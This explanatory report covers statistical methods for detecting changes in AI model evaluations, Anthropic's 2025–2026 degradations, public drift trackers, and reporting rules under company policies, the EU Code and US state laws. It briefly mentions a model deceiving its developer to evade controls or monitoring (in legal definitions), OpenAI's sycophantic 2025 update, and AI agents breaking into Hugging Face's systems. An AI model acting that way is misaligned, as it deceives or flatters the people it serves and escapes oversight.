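The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 indicators, each needs a p-value below 0.00125, or a z-score of 3.23 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%, whether or not the indicators are related. But the minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 to 4.1 standard errors, so the evaluator needs about twice as many questions to detect the same change. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the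 same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Evaluators can also limit the false discovery rate, as Xu and Wu did for individual questions. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of rank × 0.05 / number of tests. The evaluator finds the last p-value at or below its limit, then reports that result and every result before it in the ranking.

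Kübler and colleagues tested five 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, which makes 30 comparisons with the original model. Applying their one-sided McNemar test to the published counts for each comparison gives five p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two.

| Rank | Version and benchmark | Questions lost | Questions gained | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
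| 1 | 8-bit cache, MATH | 448 | 347 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 8-bit cache, MMLU-Pro | 479 | 393 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 8-bit weights, GPQA | 17 | 4 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 8-bit weights, MuSR | 10 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 8-bit weights and activations, MuSR | 20 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.0083 |

None of the other 25 p-values is below its limit, so the procedure flags the first three losses. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.0017 for every test, flags only the first. The third loss could still be due to chance, because the version with both weights and activations in 8 bits lost 27 GPQA questions and gained 24. Such a nearly even split would be odd if 8-bit weights harmed performance on that benchmark.

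False-discovery control suits an evaluator choosing which results to investigate, but the stricter family-wise control is better for public claims, where even one false claim is embarrassing.

Another option is to name a few primary indicators in advance and correct only for those. With three, the required z-score is 2.39. The evaluator can still look at the other 37, but should describe any change in them as a lead to follow up.

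Retesting the indicators that appear to have changed is often better than applying a strict correction. The evaluator tests all 40 indicators at the 5% level, then repeats any significant test on new questions and requires a significant change in the same direction. An unchanged indicator passes both stages with probability 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.00125, which equals the Bonferroni threshold for 40 tests. If each test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the two stages together detect it 64% of the time, compared with 33% for a single test with the Bonferroni correction. This higher detection rate is a good reason to start with a loose threshold for indicators of danger, where missing a change could cause harm.

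Requiring a minimum magnitude also prevents many false alarms. In the running example, the minimum-effect test reports an improvement in an unchanged indicator about 0.1% of the time. With 40 such indicators and no correction, a false alarm would occur at about 3% of releases.

### One decision from several benchmarks

Sometimes the evaluator needs a single answer, such as whether a cheaper version of a model is worse than the original. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to get one.

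The pooled test treats all the benchmarks as one large benchmark and adds up the questions lost and gained. It works best when the loss is spread evenly across the benchmarks. It can miss a loss that affects only a small benchmark, because gains or noise on the large ones can hide it.

The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and uses simulation to find how often chance alone would make the worst result across all the benchmarks at least that bad. It works best when one benchmark is affected, and it can miss small losses spread over many.

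Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values into the statistic −2 Σ ln pᵢ, so several moderately small p-values can add up to strong evidence. In the paper's simulations, with up to 20 benchmarks, its power usually fell between those of the other two methods. It assumes the benchmarks are independent, so overlap between them can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The tests can disagree, as these p-values show.

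| Modified version | Pooled | Max drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The 8B version lost a net 20 questions on two small benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, but gained a net 25 on the much larger MMLU-Pro. Pooling the benchmarks lets the gain cancel the loss. The 70B version lost a little on MMLU-Pro, where pooling has the advantage.

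Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests is significant. At the 5% level this could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it stayed lower in their simulations. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% would mean counting a test as significant only if its p-value is below 0.017, which is 5% divided by three. The 70B version would then no longer be flagged, though the 8B version still would. The paper's claim that the method can detect a drop of 0.3% rests on the 70B version's loss of 0.29 points, so the evidence for it is weaker than the pooled p-value suggests. Dividing by three is stricter than necessary, because all three tests use the same data, and the 70B result is probably borderline.

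Splitting MMLU-Pro by subject would change the max-drop and Fisher results but not the pooled result. An evaluator who uses max-drop or Fisher therefore has to choose the grouping before seeing the data.

### Watching one indicator over time

Factories have monitored noisy measurements since the 1920s with control charts, which plot each new result and raise an alarm when one falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. With those limits, an unchanged process raises a false alarm about once in 370 checks. The chart catches large, sudden changes quickly but is slow to catch small, lasting ones, because it checks each result separately.

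A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of a fixed set of tasks on average, its daily score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator wants to catch a lasting drop of 5 points. Each day the evaluator updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + 60 − today's score − 2.5)

The 2.5 points are an allowance, set at half the drop the evaluator wants to detect. Subtracting it pulls the total back towards zero when the true score hasn't fallen. The evaluator raises an alarm when the total exceeds 25 points. Here is a possible run after the agent's true score has fallen to 55%.

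| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 58 | 52 | 62 | 54 | 50 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 52 |
| Total | 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 15 | 20.5 | 26 |

The alarm comes on day 9, even though no score was more than 10 points below the baseline. The next table compares the average time to an alarm with that of a control chart that has the same false alarm rate and a lower limit about 15 points below the baseline. The comparison assumes that the daily scores are independent and normally distributed.

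| True drop | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 930 days | 930 days |
| 2.5 points | 200 days | 38 days |
| 5 points | 52 days | 10 days |
| 15 points | 2 days | 3 days |

The CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If the evaluator estimates the baseline from the first two weeks, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points. A baseline that is too high by that amount cuts the average time to a false alarm from 930 days to about 130.

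### Rare failures and tests that allow constant checking

Daily failure rates are almost useless for tracking rare failures. With 1,000 trials a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 90% of days have no failures. Charting the number of trials between failures avoids this problem.

One short gap between failures is weak evidence of a change, so the evaluator might raise an alarm only when five successive failures fall within 5,000 trials. At the old rate, the four gaps between them would span 40,000 trials on average, and the chance that they fit into 5,000 is about 0.2%. If the failure rate rises tenfold, that chance is 74%, so the alarm usually comes within the first several failures. If the rate only doubles, the alarm will probably take more than 250,000 trials.

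Other tests stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results. A simple one for comparing two models starts with a score of 1. The evaluator multiplies the score by 1.2 for each question that only the new model answers correctly, and by 0.8 for each question that only the old model answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, both outcomes are equally likely, so the score does not rise on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and report an improvement as soon as the score reaches 20.

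This freedom reduces sensitivity somewhat. In the running example, 30 gains and 15 losses bring the score to only 8.4, although the exact one-sided test for a fixed number of questions gives a p-value of 0.018. If two-thirds of the changed questions continued to be gains, the score would reach 20 after about 64 changed questions, which would require roughly 700 benchmark questions instead of 500.

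### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

The first of the three bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests, according to Anthropic. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic began to increase that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message, while others saw normal performance.

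The bug in early August would have been very hard to detect from an average over all traffic. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower and made up 0.8% of traffic, the average would fall by 0.16 points. For a model that scores around 70%, detecting that drop would take more than 600,000 questions. If the evaluator tested each type of server separately, about 90 questions per type would be enough. But Claude runs on three kinds of hardware and several companies' platforms, so separate tests would multiply the number of indicators and require the corrections above.

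The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A check for unexpected characters can detect this without a benchmark average, and Anthropic has since added one. The third bug sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration when Claude was choosing the next one.

Anthropic wrote that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. The company said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

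The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had different causes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had detected the loss but misjudged whether it was large enough to matter.

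The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from those the public used.

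The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Tracking fewer indicators to avoid false alarms would have made it easier to miss a drop like this. Anthropic now plans broader tests for every change to these instructions, along with gradual releases.

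According to Fortune (2026), the company had earlier pointed out that it announced two changes in its public changelog. Users can learn from a changelog what a company changed, but not how much worse the product became.

An outside audit also found signs of the problem. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from doing research before editing code to editing first. Such changes may appear before a benchmark score moves. But an auditor who starts after complaints have begun can choose among many measures, so her findings are more useful for locating a fault than for estimating its size. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her findings.

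### Public daily trackers

In January 2026, the company Marginlab's public tracker ran Claude Code on 50 software tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* says the tasks come from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro and that the tracker uses the ordinary Claude Code program so that the results match what users experience. A change in the score can therefore come from the program or the model. The tracker also records run time, cost and the number of tool calls, which can help explain a change.

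One tracker calculates 95% confidence intervals for daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports a significant difference in any of them, according to the rule quoted in an online discussion reproduced by frontpage. The daily threshold was ±14 points, so only a very large fault would show up in one day. A week of results would lower the threshold to about 5 points, and four weeks would lower it to about 2.6.

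Commenters criticised the daily threshold and suggested a correction for multiple comparisons. The daily test may raise fewer false alarms than its 5% level implies, because the usual formula overstates the noise if the tracker uses the same 50 tasks each day.

At the time, the tracker reported a significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. With 1,500 results, that is about 3.1 standard errors if the baseline is known exactly, but only 2.2 if it is estimated from an equally long period. The drop was probably real, but the tracker couldn't show what caused it.

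A co-author of SWE-bench recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. If half the variance comes from randomness in the agent's answers, ten runs would cut the standard deviation of the daily score from about 5 points to 0.65, but would require 60 times as many attempts. The tracker's developers say their 50 daily tasks cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's standard prices, so ten daily runs of 300 tasks would cost at least $6,000 a day. A weekly average or a CUSUM makes better use of the data the developers already collect.

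The co-author also noted that overloaded servers could make scores vary. Others replied that a tracker should detect this variation, since users experience it too. The tracker would have to run at several times of day and compare the scores, because a daily average would hide the differences.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a second tracker, which follows Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 90% intervals. Even if neither agent changed, about one daily interval in ten would miss the true rate, or around 19 over 95 days across both agents. Readers who treat each miss as a change will see many improvements and declines that never happened.

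User complaints can't replace such measurements. In the discussion on frontpage, the developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements before they had reached users, and people immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance.

### Choosing which results to report

A developer who tracks many indicators can nearly always find one that improved. If 40 independent indicators are unchanged, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement is 64%. The largest apparent gain will average about 2.2 standard errors, which is more than 4 points for a typical pair of models on a 500-question benchmark. Reporting that gain alone would be truthful, but it would mislead readers who don't see the other 39 results.

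A critic who wants to show that the new model is worse also has a 64% chance of finding a significant decline. Both sides can also choose among harnesses, scoring rules, earlier models and ways of grouping benchmarks, which gives them more results to pick from.

To avoid selective reporting, an evaluator can publish the list of indicators before testing the model, with the smallest change that would matter and the test for each, and then report every result. A release report might say that 3 of 40 indicators changed, 20 were practically unchanged, 15 were undecided and 2 could not be measured, with an estimate and interval for each one measured. The evaluator can put the primary indicators first and the rest in an appendix. If the report leaves out the unchanged and undecided results, readers can't tell whether three changes are more than chance would produce.

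The list also has to carry over from one release to the next. A developer who can quietly drop an indicator after a bad result can still select what readers see. When an indicator becomes too easy or turns out to be flawed, the developer should explain why they are retiring it and publish its last result.

When the list of indicators is fixed, developers may train their models to do well on the listed tests. An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping some of the questions secret. A fixed list will also miss new kinds of failure, so developers should remain free to report surprises, labelled as unplanned findings, and should add an indicator for them to the next release's list. OpenAI could have reported the sycophancy of its 2025 update this way, without waiting for a formal indicator.

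## What changes do company policies and laws require developers to report?

The EU's code of practice for advanced AI and the laws of California and New York mostly let companies decide how far a benchmark score must move before they have to report it. None of them sets a threshold of its own, though they do set deadlines for reporting incidents.

The rules use three kinds of trigger. A level trigger applies when a model reaches a fixed point, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A change trigger applies when a measure has changed by a stated amount since an earlier model, such as a fourfold increase in computing power. An event trigger applies when something happens once, such as a death. Noise in test scores can mistakenly set off a level or change trigger, but not an event trigger.

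### Company policies

The leading companies wrote their own rules before these laws existed, and the early versions specified how much change should trigger new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts computing power and more efficient training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

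Anthropic later relaxed its time limit. Version 2.2 of its policy, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to May 14, 2025, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

The companies used these numbers to decide when to test a model, not which results to publish. The numbers needed little allowance for noise, because a company knows the date exactly and knows quite precisely how much computing power it has used. Their weakness is that a model can become more dangerous without much extra time or computing power.

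Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since February 24, 2026, centres on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. It still has a trigger based on change, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic itself judges whether its models have met it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework relies mainly on two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. One Critical level includes a specific rate of change, reached when AI produces a generation of model improvements in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

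Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also uses levels, but each early-warning test has a lower alert threshold. The company sets this threshold so that a model triggers the alert before it could reach the dangerous level between rounds of tests. The margin also gives some protection against a score that noise has made too low. If a model reaches a dangerous level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to inform the government, which is a weaker promise than a duty to report by a deadline.

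### Updates under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted in 2025. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

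Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were less informative than they seemed.

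The Code gives no number for how large such a change must be, and the company makes the first judgement. If the company changed the model, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must then give the AI Office access within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one it has approved internally. This deadline therefore doesn't limit how long the company takes to decide that a change is material.

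A separate rule covers gradual changes that may each seem immaterial. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

Companies also have to set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and apply a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests. They choose when to run quicker tests during development, based on time or computing power, for example. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that a test is sound, similar to NIST's advice on error bars. But they don't specify a significance level, a level of statistical power or the size of the safety margin.

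### The test for "similarly safe or safer" models

If a model passes this test, its developer is exempt from several duties, including outside evaluation. FAR.AI's talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company shows that the largest model is safe and protects the smaller two in a similar way, it has little more to do for those two.

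The new model must not present a materially different risk scenario from the reference model, and the company must not know of any differences that would materially increase the risk. On every relevant benchmark, the new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially increase the risk.

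If a company tolerated no rise in benchmark scores, almost no new model would pass. A new model that was exactly as capable as the old one would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks. If the company tolerated any rise that was not significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the same model would pass all ten about 60% of the time.

However, that tolerance would reward companies for running small tests, as significance tests generally do. The Code seems to rule this out, since it calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error. A company could follow this reading by using a non-inferiority test with a small, fixed margin for each benchmark.

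The reference model must either predate the Code or have undergone the full risk assessment, which limits gradual drift from one model to the next. The Code is less clear about whether an exempted model can later serve as a reference model.

### Incidents in the EU and three US states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but many of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

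California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

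A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Illinois' definitions are very similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

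These numbers measure harm, not changes in an indicator. Deception is the only situation that can count as an incident before anyone is harmed, and the only one that requires a comparison. The risk must have increased, but the definition doesn't specify by how much or compared with what. If a model's rate of deception doubled on a test designed to measure it, the developer would not have to report an incident.

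The EU Code covers a wider range of events. The table shows when the first report is due and what starts the clock.

| Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Company learns that its model was involved |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU: death | 10 days | Same |
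| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days | Company discovers the incident |
| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours | Company determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |

California and New York shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, Illinois gives developers 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, to report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

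When AI agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's five-day deadline applies if the breach is serious. Under the state definition, if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, the developer probably has to report the attack only if the agents also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

These rules require much less evidence than a significance test does. In the EU, a company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. This makes sense for an early warning, since proof could arrive after the deadline. The company can correct its account later, in updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

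The reports are less useful for measuring trends. Under the EU Code, a company may combine several similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports can stay flat even as incidents increase. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymized totals from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Neither law requires companies to include the number of conversations or tasks in an incident report, so readers will not be able to calculate a failure rate from the totals.

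### Risk assessments under the state laws

California's law also requires regular disclosures even when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York has a similar rule, but the state must agree to any other schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026).

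California and New York require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The framework must also describe the capability thresholds the developer uses, but neither law sets those thresholds or requires developers to allow for noise.

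A threshold that a company chose voluntarily can become legally binding, because California and New York can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### One result under different rules

Suppose a developer updates a model already on the market. The old version completed 92 of 200 hacking tasks (46%), and the new one completes 104 (52%). The new version completes 30 tasks that the old one failed and fails 18 that the old one completed, so the 6-point rise has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to +12.7. The update raised effective compute by 20%, and the company did its last full assessment two months ago.

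| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Report when the score reaches 50% | Report |
| Investigate when the score reaches an alert threshold of 40% | The old version had already reached it |
| Report a rise of at least 5 points | Report if only the estimate counts, undecided if the interval does |
| Reassess after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements | No reassessment |
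| EU: update the model report | Depends on whether the rise weakens the company's justification |
| EU: treat the model as similarly safe or safer | Difficult to justify |
| State laws: report a critical safety incident | No report |

The rule with a 50% level is simple, but noise in the scores can change its result. Even if the new version's true score is 52%, it would score below 50% on another 200 tasks about a quarter of the time. The 5-point rule has the same problem, because the data are compatible with no rise. Noise doesn't affect the compute rule, but that rule would ignore a rise from 46% to 90% if the company achieved it with little extra computing power.

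Under the EU Code, a company that had justified the release by saying the model fails most hacking tasks would have good reason to update its report. A company that had instead relied on safeguards against misuse could argue that nothing material had changed.

If criminals used the old version to shut down a power station, with serious and irreversible effects, the company would have two days to report this in the EU, even though no score had changed. In California, it might not have to report the attack, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

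### The argument over "material" changes

The argument for broad words such as "material" is that a precise rule would soon be out of date. A legal threshold of a 5-point change on one benchmark would stop working once models scored near 100%. Companies could also stay below the threshold by releasing several small updates, and a 5-point change may be trivial for one indicator and alarming for another. Samwald and colleagues say that readers should interpret the Code according to its purpose, particularly because AI is developing fast. A statement introducing the safety chapter, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, says that drafting the chapter involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

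The argument against a materiality standard is that the company usually decides what is material, and reporting can cost it money or delay a release. The company can dismiss an unwelcome rise as noise and present an equally uncertain improvement as progress. Two companies with the same result could reach opposite decisions, and a regulator would struggle to prove that either had broken the rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 has only "partial or vague alignment" with the governance principles it was compared against.

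Fines can make the problem worse because they put companies with clearer rules at greater legal risk. If a company promises in its framework to report any rise of more than 5 points, a regulator can easily tell whether it kept the promise. A violation is much harder to prove if the company only promised to report "significant" rises.

The laws limit this discretion in some ways. The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office all relevant test results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can form their own view. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois requires independent audits, and an auditor could check whether a company applies its thresholds consistently.

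Accountants use both a fixed number and judgement to decide whether an error is material. Many treat an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts as immaterial. In 1999, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted such a figure as a starting point but said that accountants must also consider the circumstances, because a smaller error can matter, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

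AI companies could do something similar under the EU Code, which already requires them to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A company could state that it will update its report unless the upper end of the 90% interval for any rise in hacking ability is below 5 points, and that it will also report smaller rises that create a new danger. In the example above, the upper end is 11.7 points, so the company would have to update its report or test the model on more tasks to show that the true rise is below 5 points.
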